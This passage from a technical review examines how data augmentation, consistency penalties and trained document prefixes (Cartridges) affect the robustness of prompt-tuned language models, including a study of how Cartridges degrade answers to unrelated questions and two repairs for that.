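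Obadinma and colleagues looked for an explanation in the sentence representations, the final vectors passed to the classifier. In their plots, sentences of different classes overlapped more under P-tuning v2 than under full fine-tuning. They then applied each EDA operation to up to half of the words in a sentence and compared the garbled version with the original. The two vectors stayed almost identical under P-tuning v2, while full fine-tuning usually separated them about as much as a model built to measure sentence similarity did. When garbling changes a sentence's meaning, the original label may no longer be correct, but a prefix that barely reflects the change still has to fit that label. The researchers suggest that the small number of trained parameters then overfits to this noise.

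This account fits the larger model better than the smaller one. When trained on garbled copies, RoBERTa averaged 81.9% with P-tuning v2 and 87.1% with full fine-tuning. On BERT, P-tuning v2 did slightly better, at 77.9% against 76.4%. In the first table, RoBERTa also lost about as much from ordinary augmentation under full fine-tuning as it did with prefixes, so most of the harm there cannot be peculiar to prefixes.

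To remedy this, the researchers added a contrastive loss on the sentence vectors and gave less weight to altered copies that had drifted far from the original. Together, these changes raised accuracy in 13 of 16 comparisons, by about 1 point on average. On RoBERTa, accuracy was still more than a point lower than with no augmentation. The researchers did not report results for the contrastive loss on unaltered data, so part of the gain may be unrelated to augmentation.

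Random edits have had similarly mixed results elsewhere. *Technical Report -- Competition Solution for Prompt Tuning using Pretrained Language Model* (2022) describes a competition entry in which only two of the four EDA operations, random insertion and random swapping, improved test results by more than chance would explain. Tuning deep prompts on the enlarged data took too long, so the entrants used the extra copies to train a separate small classifier.

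Paraphrases from a language model are less destructive than random edits. Kongsomjit and colleagues had only 539 examples for training the model that translates soft prompts into text, so they added ten paraphrases of each written instruction. With the paraphrases, the translator overfit less and its ROUGE-L score rose from 0.12 to 0.18, but the experiment did not test the robustness of the soft prompts themselves.

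Obadinma and colleagues' scores all come from validation data from the same source as the training data, so they do not show whether altered copies help in a new domain.

### Paraphrased instructions and a KL penalty

Instruction-tuned models train on many tasks stated in words, but they can still depend heavily on the exact wording. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, asked 36 graduate students to write new instructions for MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and BBL, a small selection of tasks from the BIG-bench collection. Across five models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, average accuracy was 2.2 to 5.6 points lower with the students' instructions than with wordings from the models' training. In one test with an 11-billion-parameter model, an instruction that had appeared in training but was for the wrong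 task did better than a correct instruction that had not appeared in training.

Their remedy trains a prefix in front of the instruction and leaves the model frozen. GPT-4 paraphrased the instructions of about 1,000 items from each model's original training collection. Each batch contains an item with its original instruction and the same item with paraphrases. The loss has two parts:

loss = cross-entropy on the correct answer + λ × KL(answer probabilities with the original, answer probabilities with the paraphrase)

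KL, which OPTIMA and PromptSRC also use, measures the distance between probability distributions. The penalty is zero when the model gives the same probabilities under both wordings.

In an invented example, the review "A dull film with two good jokes" has the correct label "negative". The batch contains the review under four wordings. The KL column gives the divergence from the original wording to the paraphrase.

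| Wording | Probability of "negative" | Cross-entropy | KL term |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this review positive or negative?" (original) | 0.90 | 0.11 | – |
| "Label the review as positive or negative." | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| "Was the critic's verdict positive or negative?" | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| "positive/negative??" | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.79 |

The second row's KL term is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.04. The cross-entropy averages 0.51 over the four wordings, and the KL term averages 0.35 over the three paraphrases. If λ is 1, the batch loss is 0.51 + 0.35 = 0.86.

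Now suppose another soft prompt gives "negative" a probability of 0.6 under all four wordings. Its cross-entropy is also 0.51, so ordinary training on paraphrases would not favour either prompt. The second prompt's KL term is zero, so its total loss is 0.51, compared with 0.86 for the first. It also gets all four answers right, whereas the first prompt fails on the last wording. The KL term must be combined with cross-entropy, because a prompt that confidently answers "positive" under every wording would also have a KL term of zero.

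Sun and colleagues tested each part of their method separately. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where "old" means wordings from the models' original training and "new" means the students' wordings.

| Model | What they trained | MMLU, old | MMLU, new | BBL, old | BBL, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-3B | Nothing further | 48.1 | 47.5 | 56.1 | 51.9 |
| Flan-T5-3B | All weights, paraphrases | 39.4 | 40.1 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
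| Flan-T5-3B | All weights, paraphrases and KL | 41.8 | 43.6 | 47.7 | 43.1 |
| Flan-T5-3B | Prefix, paraphrases | 48.1 | 47.6 | 55.9 | 52.1 |
| Flan-T5-3B | Prefix, paraphrases and KL | 48.1 | 47.9 | 55.9 | 53.7 |
| Alpaca-7B | Nothing further | 41.9 | 39.7 | 47.6 | 42.9 |
| Alpaca-7B | All weights, paraphrases | 40.3 | 39.1 | 44.4 | 42.1 |
| Alpaca-7B | All weights, paraphrases and KL | 39.7 | 40.2 | 45.6 | 42.8 |
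| Alpaca-7B | Prefix, paraphrases | 42.1 | 40.0 | 47.5 | 43.0 |
| Alpaca-7B | Prefix, paraphrases and KL | 42.4 | 41.8 | 47.9 | 46.6 |

Training the prefix on paraphrases alone added only 0.1 to 0.3 points on new wordings. The KL term added a further 0.3 to 3.6 points. On BBL, the gap between old and new wordings shrank from 4.7 points to 1.3 for Alpaca and from 4.2 to 2.2 for Flan-T5. Flan-T5 lost between 4 and 10 points after full fine-tuning on the same small set of items, which the KL term only partly prevented, while the frozen model with a prefix lost at most 0.2 points anywhere.

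People wrote the test wordings and GPT-4 wrote the training paraphrases, so the improvement extended beyond the style of the training set. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it was modest. Unlike most soft prompts in this report, their prefix was trained on a broad mix of tasks, so the result may not carry over to a prompt trained only to classify film reviews.

### The consistency penalty in weight training

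Several later studies applied the same ideas to the model's weights, either directly or through LoRA. Their results concern soft prompts only by analogy.

In *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to interpret requests to a voice assistant, such as "wake me up at five am this week". They then altered the requests with synonyms, sound-alike words or paraphrases. Their method, PPCL, adds the cross-entropy on the original request, the cross-entropy on the altered copy and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two outputs. This divergence compares each output distribution with the average of the two, so their order doesn't matter. It is 0.21 between the original and the last wording in the example batch.

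Paraphrasing cut the fine-tuned model's accuracy at identifying the user's intent by 8.6%. The researchers then measured how much of that loss each addition recovered:

| Added to ordinary fine-tuning | Altered copies | Share of lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence term only | 6,000 | 9% |
| Cross-entropy on altered copies | 6,000 | 31% |
| Cross-entropy on altered copies | 50,000 | 57% |
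| Both (PPCL) | 6,000 | 57% |

The consistency penalty therefore had about the same effect as using eight times as much augmented data. It helped much less against sound-alike words, raising recovery from 46% to 47%. Qiang and colleagues tested on the same kinds of alteration they used in training.

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, ran a harder test in September 2026. They trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 others whose tasks, such as resolving pronouns and completing stories, did not occur in training. All the templates were written by people, and most datasets had at least four. The four models were Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, with full fine-tuning, and Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, with LoRA. Sadrieh and Štefánik left out Sun and colleagues' method because it adds soft prompts. They compared these strategies:

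- **Single** uses one template per dataset, as in ordinary instruction tuning.
- **All shuffled** mixes all templates and examples at random.
- **One at a time** uses all templates, but each batch contains only one.
- **All in one batch** puts every template of an example into the same batch.
- **PPCL** adds the divergence penalty.
- **CoIN** adds a contrastive loss that groups the model's internal vectors by example, whatever the template.

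The table gives ROUGE-L on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over the four models, for the average, worst and best template of each test dataset.

| Strategy | Average template | Worst template | Best template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 56.7 | 36.3 | 68.3 |
| One at a time | 59.9 | 44.2 | 69.1 |
| All shuffled | 59.9 | 41.5 | 68.7 |
| All in one batch | 59.6 | 44.1 | 68.0 |
| PPCL | 59.0 | 40.9 | 68.4 |
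| CoIN | 58.9 | 42.6 | 67.9 |

Every strategy with several templates beat the single template, mainly by improving the worst case. Neither added loss beat using several templates alone on these averages, although CoIN had the highest average score on Qwen3 8B, and PPCL had the highest on Llama 3.1 8B when the researchers scored models by which answer option they ranked highest.

The gains depended on model size. Using one template at a time raised the worst-template score from 21.0 to 36.3 on the smallest Llama and from 30.8 to 44.9 on the smallest Qwen, but lowered it from 51.9 to 49.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. With every method, the gap between the best and worst templates remained large, at 40% to 57% of performance.

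PPCL produced the consistency its loss targets, but only on familiar tasks. On new examples from the training tasks, it made both Llama models' outputs more consistent across templates than any other method did. On the unseen tasks, the small Llama trained with PPCL was the least consistent of all. The single-template version of that model was the most consistent there but had the lowest average score, so consistency is a poor substitute for accuracy. The difference between familiar and unseen tasks may also explain why these results differ from those of Qiang and colleagues, whose test requests closely resembled their training requests.

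### Conflicting gradients

The three ways of scheduling templates use the same examples and wordings, but their worst-case scores differ by up to 2.7 points in the table. Sadrieh and Štefánik trace some of the differences to the gradients, which set the direction of each training step. When they calculated a separate gradient for each template, at least two of the gradients had opposite signs on 57% to 64% of the trained parameters. Averaging the gradients cancelled 18% to 20% of their size. The conflict was strongest in the earliest layers, where the exact wording matters most. Using one template per batch keeps these opposing gradients out of the same update.

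This evidence is relevant to the KL method because Sun and colleagues need an original and its paraphrases in the same batch to compare them. The measurements cover only weights, so it is not known whether a soft prompt suffers from the same conflict.

In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) tries to resolve the conflict directly with PROMPT-TIES, which drops the smallest gradient entries, chooses a direction for each parameter and averages only the gradients that point that way. If four wordings give one parameter the gradients 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.5, the plain average is 0.1. Their sum is positive, so PROMPT-TIES averages only the three positive gradients, which gives 0.3. This method and a close variant nearly halved the variation in scores between wordings of the same example in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of overall accuracy.

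The thesis also shows why choosing one good wording is not enough. Suppose one wording gets only the first half of a test set right and another gets only the second half right. Both score 50%, but every answer depends on the wording. Sadrieh calculated how much of the variation between wordings came from the best wording changing from example to example. This share averaged 54% over the models and test datasets and passed 70% on two of the datasets.

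### Variety or extra training

Augmentation usually adds training steps as well as variety, and either could produce the gain. Sadrieh and Štefánik checked this on their two small models by training the single-template version for five passes through the data instead of one. The worst-template score rose from 30.8 to 35.4 on Qwen3 0.6B and from 21.0 to 24.2 on Llama 3.2 1B. The augmented version that used one template at a time reached 44.9 and 36.3, so extra steps explain at most a third of the improvement.

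*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test, using OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns a camera image and an instruction into robot actions. Its developers had fine-tuned it on ten simulated tasks, each with a single fixed instruction. Li and colleagues trained it further with LoRA on the same demonstrations, using 210 phrasings of the ten instructions. They also trained a control model for the same number of steps on the same data with the original instructions. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts, out of 250 per cell.

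| Model | Original instruction | Paraphrase from the training pool | Paraphrase withheld from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 85.6 | 47.6 | 57.6 |
| Control, original wording only | 82.8 | 50.8 | 56.4 |
| Varied wording | 81.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 |

The control gained 3 points on the training paraphrases and the model with varied wording gained 36, so the varied wording accounted for nearly all of the gain. A second training run gave a similar result. Adding a symmetric KL penalty made no measurable difference, whereas in Sun and colleagues' trial the prefix gained almost nothing until they added one. The two trials differ in too many ways to say why, but the robot model may have had so much accuracy to recover that varied wording alone was enough.

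Li and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that the model was robust to paraphrases only because it ignored the instruction. When they gave it the instruction for a different task in the same scene, it completed the original task in only 2.8% of attempts, which means that it was still following the instruction.

Using several prompt templates can also make up for having less training data. *Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning* reports that training on a third of the data with three templates worked about as well as training on all of it with one.

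### How far the gains reach

Augmentation can cover only the kinds of change sampled in the training set, and the evidence is mixed on whether its benefits extend to other kinds. In the robot trial, the withheld phrasings used a different register, with polite openings and filler words, and the gain carried over in full. Typos and odd capitalisation, which were also absent from training, lowered the original model's performance by 28.8 points and the augmented model's by 6.8. The 6.8-point loss was the largest remaining for any type of change, but it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A language model wrote all of these phrasings, and Li and colleagues note that instructions from people would be a stronger test.

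In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) compared the damage from word swaps and character edits. They adapted Sun and colleagues' alignment idea to LoRA, training the model so that its internal vector for a damaged instruction matched the one for the clean instruction. They also tried asking a model to repair the instruction before use instead. The table gives the percentage of accuracy lost to the damage, averaged over two models and three classification tasks.

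| Defence | Word swaps | Character edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4 | 7.7 |
| Alignment with LoRA | 11.3 | 5.3 |
| Repair by the unmodified model | 13.0 | 1.6 |
| Repeated repair by a fine-tuned model | 7.2 | 3.0 |

Alignment recovered about a third of the loss from either character edits or word swaps. Plain repair did better on character edits and slightly worse on word swaps. Someone with a soft prompt could use repair without retraining, by rewriting each request into the format the prompt was trained with. That works only while the system can recognise the request. When Li and colleagues matched each reworded robot instruction to the nearest training instruction, they mismatched a quarter of the structural rewrites on one set of tasks.

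The trials above mostly used short answers or fixed labels, so long answers remain a further gap. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) points out that robustness methods usually treat the output as a whole, although a change in the prompt may destabilise only parts of it. A penalty averaged over a long answer could stay small even if one sentence reversed its meaning.

A change of domain is even harder to handle. In the earlier attention-head example, training on film reviews did not constrain the prompt's effect on legal questions. Paraphrasing the instruction does not fix this if the inputs are still film reviews. Training would need some legal text, or at least text that produces attention queries similar to those of legal questions.

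None of these training sets include off-context queries, because every request in them is for the task the prompt already serves. Training a prompt to give the same answer however people phrase the request might even make it more likely to steer the model towards that task when a query asks for something else. Covering this shift requires adding unrelated questions to the training data, which researchers have tried with learned document prefixes.

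## Learned document prefixes tested on unrelated questions

A company might keep its annual report loaded in a model while employees ask questions, some of them unrelated to the report. Researchers have tested this situation with Cartridges, trained prefixes that stand in for a long document. An irrelevant Cartridge hurt the model's answers more than the irrelevant document itself did, but two repairs that took fairly few resources removed most of the harm.

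### Turning a document into a prefix

When a model reads a document, it stores a key and a value for every token at every layer. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) report in *Cartridges* that this KV cache takes up 84 gigabytes when a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reads 128,000 tokens. They instead train a much shorter cache once per document and load it for every later question, which is a simplified form of prefix tuning. The trainable keys and values start as the ones the model computes for the document's opening tokens. On LongHealth, a set of multiple-choice questions about fictional patient records, accuracy was 55.3% with these starting values and 29.9% with random ones.

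Eyuboglu and colleagues first trained a prefix to predict the document's text, token by token. It memorised the text almost perfectly and took up 107 times less memory than the full cache. But the model did badly on other requests, such as questions that required reasoning about the same document.

Self-study replaces the raw text with conversations that the model writes about it:

1. A program picks a passage of 512 to 4,096 tokens from the document.
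2. It draws one of five kinds of generic instruction, which ask for a question, a summary, a restructuring of the information, a practical use or something creative.
3. The model reads the passage and the instruction and writes a user's message.
4. A second copy of the model, which has the passage but not the instruction, writes the reply.

The program repeats this tens of thousands of times. Varying the instructions helps with some documents. One test document was a textbook of Kalamang, a language with little written text, and the task was to translate Kalamang into English. Eyuboglu and colleagues scored the translations by chrF, which measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with a reference, on a scale of 0 to 100. The score was 24.1 with one generic instruction and 32.0 with all five kinds. On a set of research papers, the variety made no clear difference.

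The prefix then learns from the conversations by context distillation. The teacher is the frozen model with the passage in view, and the student is the same model with the Cartridge instead:

loss = sum over all conversations and tokens of KL(teacher's next-token probabilities ‖ student's next-token probabilities)

Next-token training on the same conversations would reward only the token that appears in the text. If the teacher gives "June" a probability of 0.6 and "early" 0.3, and the conversation contains "early", next-token training pushes the probability of "early" towards 1, while distillation pushes the student towards the teacher's probabilities for both words. With distillation, each token therefore provides more information about how the model behaves when it has the document.

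On the same synthetic data, distillation scored 33.5 chrF on Kalamang (33.2 in the appendix) and next-token training scored 24.9. On LongHealth, distillation scored 51.3% and next-token training scored 47.6%. Eyuboglu and colleagues acknowledge that longer next-token training might close the gap.

With the full recipe, a Cartridge performed as well as the model with the whole text in its context, while using up to 10 times less memory on LongHealth and up to 100 times less on the research papers. Training one took about 30 minutes on eight high-end GPUs, or 4 GPU-hours, which is worthwhile only if people ask many questions about the same document.

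In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, Shepard (2026) independently repeated the Cartridge training recipe on LongHealth with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Accuracy was 41.5% with no relevant text, 48.7% with the untrained starting prefix and 59.2% after training, but no Cartridge size both met Shepard's accuracy target and compressed the record tenfold. Training also introduced errors, even on questions about the Cartridge's own document. Of 1,000 answers, it corrected 195 but spoiled 90 that the untrained prefix had got right.

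### An early test on exam questions

Eyuboglu and colleagues also ran one small test on unrelated questions, loading Cartridges of various sizes and asking the model exam questions from MMLU. As the Cartridge grew from 0.15 to 0.96 gigabytes, accuracy fell only from 54.7% to 54.3%. With LoRA adapters, which store the document in weight changes, accuracy fell to 45.3% at about the same size. They concluded that prefixes lose much less accuracy than LoRA outside their own domain.

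That conclusion is based on comparing Cartridges with each other and with LoRA, not with the model alone. According to the appendix, the LoRA score falls from 60.0%. If 60.0% is roughly what the model scores with nothing added, even the smallest Cartridge lowered the score by about 5 points.

In the same experiments, training did much more damage when it could change the first key and value in the cache, with MMLU accuracy dipping below 30% in some runs. That pair belongs to a marker for the start of the text, which attracts a large share of attention in every input. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore froze the pair, and later studies have done the same.

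### Two measures of a document prefix

In September 2026, Laguna and colleagues at Apple published what appears to be the first study devoted to the effect of Cartridges on unrelated questions. They use two measures:

R+ = average, over questions about the document, of D(answers with the full document ‖ answers with the Cartridge)

R− = average, over unrelated questions, of D(answers with no document ‖ answers with the Cartridge)

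D measures how far apart two output distributions are, for example by KL divergence. An ideal Cartridge would score zero on both. The more lenient standard for R− is its value when the full document replaces the Cartridge.

The self-study loss contains only R+, because the teacher's context always includes a passage of the document. Two Cartridges could therefore have the same training loss, with an R+ of 0.1, while one has an R− of 0.02 and the other 1.5. The ordinary prompt tuning loss has the same gap, and users of Cartridges are likely to run into it.

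Laguna and colleagues estimate both measures with benchmarks instead of calculating them directly. They used four sets of documents:

| Document set | Length in tokens | Test of document knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| QASPER-16, 16 research papers joined together | 103,280 | 78 questions |
| LongHealth-10, ten fictional patient records joined together | 113,634 | 200 questions |
| MTOB, a Kalamang grammar with a word list and example sentences | 138,435 | 50 sentences to translate |
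| QuALITY-20, 20 separate narratives | 4,162–7,323 each | 357 questions |

The models were two versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma-4-E4B, all small open models. Compressed caches ranged from 0.1% to 20% of the original length. At 5%, the LongHealth-10 Cartridge replaces 113,634 tokens with about 5,700 positions.

The unrelated questions were 1,500 general-knowledge questions from two variants of MMLU and the 541 prompts of IFEval, which contain instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. The researchers also had a language model read the explanations that came with the general-knowledge answers and flag any that invented a quotation from the stored document or claimed that the document supplied the answer. It did not flag explanations that only mentioned the document.

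### What an irrelevant Cartridge does

Cartridges lowered scores for general knowledge and instruction following, and they raised the share of answers that relied on the irrelevant document more than including the full document did. Laguna and colleagues plot most of these scores as curves and print few exact figures, but the order of the methods was consistent. With two other judge models, the share was also much higher for Cartridges than for any cache that kept the document's own vectors.

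In one published example, the model had the patient records loaded and had to pick the Dalai Lama's year of birth from ten options. It attributed the sentence "The Dalai Lama was born in 1955" to the medical text, though the records contain no such sentence, and chose 1955 instead of the correct answer, 1935. When asked about the current in an LED lamp, it again attributed an invented sentence to the medical record and chose the wrong answer.

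Accuracy scores understate the damage because some contaminated answers still scored as correct. With the research papers loaded, the model answered a question about superconductors correctly but justified the answer with a quotation that the papers do not contain. With the patient records loaded, a request for a short biography of "John Doe" produced one about a man with pancreatic cancer and a course of chemotherapy. The biography passed because it avoided commas, highlighted three sections and opened with the right words. A request about documentation in SAP, a business software package, produced a list of steps for examining a patient, which also passed.

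The subjects most affected depended on the document. With a Cartridge of the patient records at 20% of the original length, accuracy fell most on law and a mixed "other" category, while philosophy had the largest rise in contaminated explanations. With the Kalamang Cartridge, the largest losses were in chemistry, physics and mathematics.

Laguna and colleagues also tested whether the model would respond that it lacked the evidence. They loaded the patient records or the research papers and asked 50 questions about other documents of the same type, such as another patient's record. They did not suggest in the prompt that the model could decline to answer.

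| What was in front of the model | Share of unanswerable questions on which it declined |
|---|---|
| Nothing, the full document, or a cache of the document's own vectors | 36–98% |
| A Cartridge | At most 10% |

This is arguably the most dangerous failure for a medical or legal system, since a user who asks about the wrong patient gets a confident answer. The model declined far less often with a Cartridge than with H2O, a method that keeps some of the document's own vectors, even when the two had equal or nearly equal accuracy on these questions. Better guessing therefore does not explain the difference.

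The researchers then looked for simpler causes.

- **Training length.** The standard recipe makes one pass through the synthetic conversations. Further passes barely changed the scores on document questions, and the off-context scores stayed at their lowered level.
- **Position.** A Cartridge places the question right after its own last position, much closer to the start than the full document would. Moving the question to its usual place reduced contamination, but most of the Cartridge's benefit on document questions disappeared as well.
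- **Size.** A larger Cartridge did not reliably help. With Gemma, the off-context scores fell as the Cartridge grew.
- **Instructions.** Telling the model to use the document only when it was relevant gave no reliable gain in accuracy. It reduced contamination in some cases but did not restore normal behaviour.

The failure also appeared with the short QuALITY narratives. It appeared with Gemma too, even though the Cartridge replaced only 4 of that model's 24 stored caches. In three-turn conversations with relevant and unrelated questions in different orders, scores were no worse than for single questions, so the failure did not build up over the turns.

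Training the prefix caused the harm, not compression itself. Before training, the prefix is just the cache of the document's opening tokens, and it left performance on unrelated questions much closer to normal. Self-study training then lowered that performance.

### Mixing general questions into training

One of the two repairs in Cartridges++ puts the missing term into training. Laguna and colleagues add examples from a broad public collection of instructions and answers, Dolci-Instruct-SFT. The teacher for these examples is the frozen model with no document and no Cartridge:

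loss = sum over document conversations of KL(model with the passage ‖ model with the Cartridge) + sum over general examples of KL(model alone ‖ model with the Cartridge)

The second sum is R−, with general instructions used to represent all unrelated questions. The Cartridge has to learn to change nothing when a question is unrelated to its document. In training on paraphrased instructions, by contrast, every example still belongs to the prompt's own task.

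γ is the fraction of answer tokens in the training set that come from general material. If the document conversations contain a million answer tokens, a γ of 5% adds about 53,000 general ones (0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.053). All versions trained for the same number of steps, so extra training cannot explain the gains.

A γ of 1% improved general knowledge and instruction following considerably and reduced contamination. Values of 5% to 10% usually brought the scores closer to those of the model alone. Very high values weakened the Cartridge's knowledge of its document, and at 100% it did not learn the document at all. Laguna and colleagues chose 5%, which lowered scores on document questions little or not at all.

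The training curves fit this account. Ordinary self-study steadily raised the loss on held-out general examples. With a γ of 10%, the Cartridge learned its document just as quickly, and this loss fell.

Mixing in general examples adds no computation when answering a question and little during training, but it requires retraining any existing Cartridge. Questions of a kind that the general examples cover poorly may still produce contaminated answers.

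### Removing the prefix when a question looks unrelated

The other repair leaves the Cartridge as it is and decides for each question whether to load it. Laguna and colleagues use a router, a small program that compares the new question with questions about the document:

1. Before deployment, the program takes about 1,700 self-study questions and runs each through the model without the Cartridge. It averages the model's internal vectors from layer 18 over the tokens of the question and stores the result.
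2. It does the same for a new question, finds the ten most similar stored questions and averages their cosine similarities to get a score.
3. If the score reaches a threshold, the model answers with the Cartridge. Otherwise it answers without any prefix.

The threshold comes from a collection of general instructions that should not trigger the Cartridge. With 100 of them, the program would sort their scores and use the 96th lowest, so about five in a hundred similar instructions would load the Cartridge by mistake. The threshold limits these errors only for questions like those in the collection, and it doesn't limit how many relevant questions the router rejects.

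In tests on the three long document sets, the router accepted over 90% of the questions about the document and rejected over 90% of the unrelated ones. The test questions were not used to build the router or set its threshold. Accuracy on unrelated questions came close to that of the model alone, and most of the Cartridge's benefit on document questions remained.

When the router mistakenly rejects a relevant question, the model has to answer it without the document. If 800 of a day's 1,000 questions are relevant and the router accepts 90% of those 800, the model answers the other 80 without the document. The mixed Cartridge avoids this failure because it is always loaded.

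Routing also adds computation. The model processes each question once without the Cartridge to get the vectors, then processes accepted questions again with the Cartridge loaded. The extra work is small for short questions with long answers. A separate small text encoder, MiniLM, did nearly as well in the tests, and with it the main model processes each question only once.

The router probably would not help with questions about the wrong patient. Its stored questions cover patient records in both general and specific terms, so a question about another patient would look similar to them and load the Cartridge. The general instructions in the mixed training set do not cover that case either. Laguna and colleagues suggest combining the two repairs but did not test the combination.

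### Caches that keep the document's own vectors

Cache eviction is a much simpler way to shorten a KV cache. It keeps some of the document's original keys and values and deletes the rest, without any training. For example, H2O keeps the most recent positions and those that received the most attention, while KVzip keeps those that matter most when the model reconstructs the text.

In the Apple study, eviction lost much more of the document than Cartridges did, especially under strong compression, but it left the model's behaviour on unrelated questions much closer to normal. On the short QuALITY narratives, eviction and even plain text summaries could match or beat Cartridges on document questions, so there is little reason to accept the side effects of a Cartridge for a document of a few thousand tokens.

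The earlier formula for a prefix's share of attention suggests why eviction does so little harm. The cache's share is M / (M + T), where M is the sum of the exponentiated scores for the cache's keys and T is the sum for the question. For example, if an irrelevant document has an M of 2 and the question has a T of 8, the document takes 20% of the attention. As long as the head receives the same query, eviction can only shrink M, because it only deletes keys. If the surviving keys sum to 0.5, their share falls to about 6%. Training can change a Cartridge's keys, and the training loss doesn't cover unrelated queries, so M could be 32 and the share 80%.

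Attention Matching lies between the two. Zweiger, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching*, keep a selection of the original keys but give each one a weight and a new value. The weights are meant to keep M at its original level. If a query gives every key an exponentiated score of 1, a document of 1,000 tokens has an M of 1,000, but 50 surviving keys have an M of only 50. Weights of 20 would restore the total. The method works in three steps:

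1. The model repeats the document and answers a few prompts about it, and the program records the queries that this produces.
2. The program keeps the keys that best account for the attention on those queries, and fits the weights so that M comes out right.
3. It fits the new values so that the output of each head is as close as possible to its output with the full cache.

The fitting uses only linear algebra, with no gradient descent. On a 60,000-token set of patient records, it took between about 15 seconds and 12 minutes on one GPU, depending on the version. The table shows how well Qwen3-4B answered questions about research papers with different shares of the cache. Its F1 score was 0.104 without the paper and 0.444 with the full paper.

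| Method | 1% of the cache | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| H2O | 0.188 | 0.310 | 0.390 |
| KVzip | 0.127 | 0.220 | 0.438 |
| Attention Matching | 0.338 | 0.416 | 0.435 |

In Zweiger and colleagues' tests, Attention Matching beat Cartridges at 50-fold compression, although they note that longer training might have improved the Cartridges. At 100-fold compression, Cartridges did better on LongHealth. In the Apple study, Attention Matching generally harmed performance on unrelated questions less than Cartridges did but more than eviction did, while Cartridges retained more information from the longer documents. Adding the router raised Attention Matching's scores on unrelated questions to the level of routed Cartridges, but routed Cartridges still retained more information from their documents.

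An inflated M may not fully explain the damage that Cartridges do. *Learned Structure in Cartridges* (Diaz, 2025) found that a Cartridge's keys rotate much less during training than its values, and that swapping keys between Cartridges for different documents reduced performance only slightly. Diaz hypothesises that keys work as stable routers and values carry the content. If so, the share of attention might change little in training, and the harm would come from what the new values add to the output. Measuring how much attention a Cartridge draws on unrelated questions, before and after training, would help distinguish these two explanations.

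Shepard found that the full document can also mislead the model when the stored text is out of date. The questions required two facts, one of which had changed, and the correction was placed next to the old text or its full cache. The model used a single correction about a third of the time, and less than a tenth of the time when the correction was among 512 revisions. When a correction named the question it answered, the model used it on over 90% of questions, but it used false corrections of this kind nearly as often.

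### Several Cartridges at once

No one seems to have repeated the Apple tests yet, but earlier work on loading several Cartridges together suggests a similar conclusion, since each extra Cartridge is an irrelevant prefix for most questions. Eyuboglu and colleagues joined pairs of separately trained Cartridges and found that the model could answer questions about both documents. In *Cartridges at Scale*, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) tried loading 20 together with Qwen3-8B, one for each patient in a LongHealth set. The questions had five options, so guessing would give 20% accuracy.

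| How the researchers trained the Cartridges | Accuracy with only the right one loaded | Accuracy with all 20 loaded |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | 73.6% | 26.0% |
| Together, in groups of 10 | 78.9% | 56.4% |
| Together, all 20 | 79.0% | 77.8% |

In joint training, a quarter of the examples place other patients' Cartridges next to the right one. The teacher's context still contains only the relevant passage, so the prefixes learn not to interfere with each other. This worked very well, again showing that a prefix interferes less once the training data include the situation in which it would interfere.

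Shepard's results are less encouraging. Accuracy fell by 26 points when eight separately trained Cartridges were loaded together instead of one. About half of the loss occurred because each Cartridge included its own start-of-text marker, when the input should contain only one. Removing the extra markers recovered 14 points. Shepard also tried to prevent the interference by drawing 30% of each Cartridge's training conversations from other documents, but accuracy still fell by 22.5 points. Hardalov and colleagues instead loaded the other Cartridges themselves during training.

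Even the Cartridges that Hardalov and colleagues trained together lowered accuracy when the relevant one was missing. In one test they loaded the Cartridges of a random selection of patients. Accuracy was 78% to 87% on questions about patients in the selection and 27% to 31% on questions about the others. Hardalov and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the model uses the correct Cartridge and not some shared memory. But the model scored 37.5% with no record at all, so loading only other patients' Cartridges made it less accurate. Every training example included the relevant Cartridge, so the prefixes were never trained on questions where none of them applied.

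For large collections, Hardalov and colleagues use a search engine to pick the documents closest to a question and load only those Cartridges. On the patient records, this used about a quarter of the tokens and matched the best result from searching the plain text. On financial reports, loading more Cartridges eventually hurt, and accuracy fell from 52.8% to 50.7% when the search returned ten text passages instead of five. Such a search engine returns the nearest documents even for an unrelated question, such as one about Saturn, so it would need a threshold like the Apple router's to protect the model from off-context queries.
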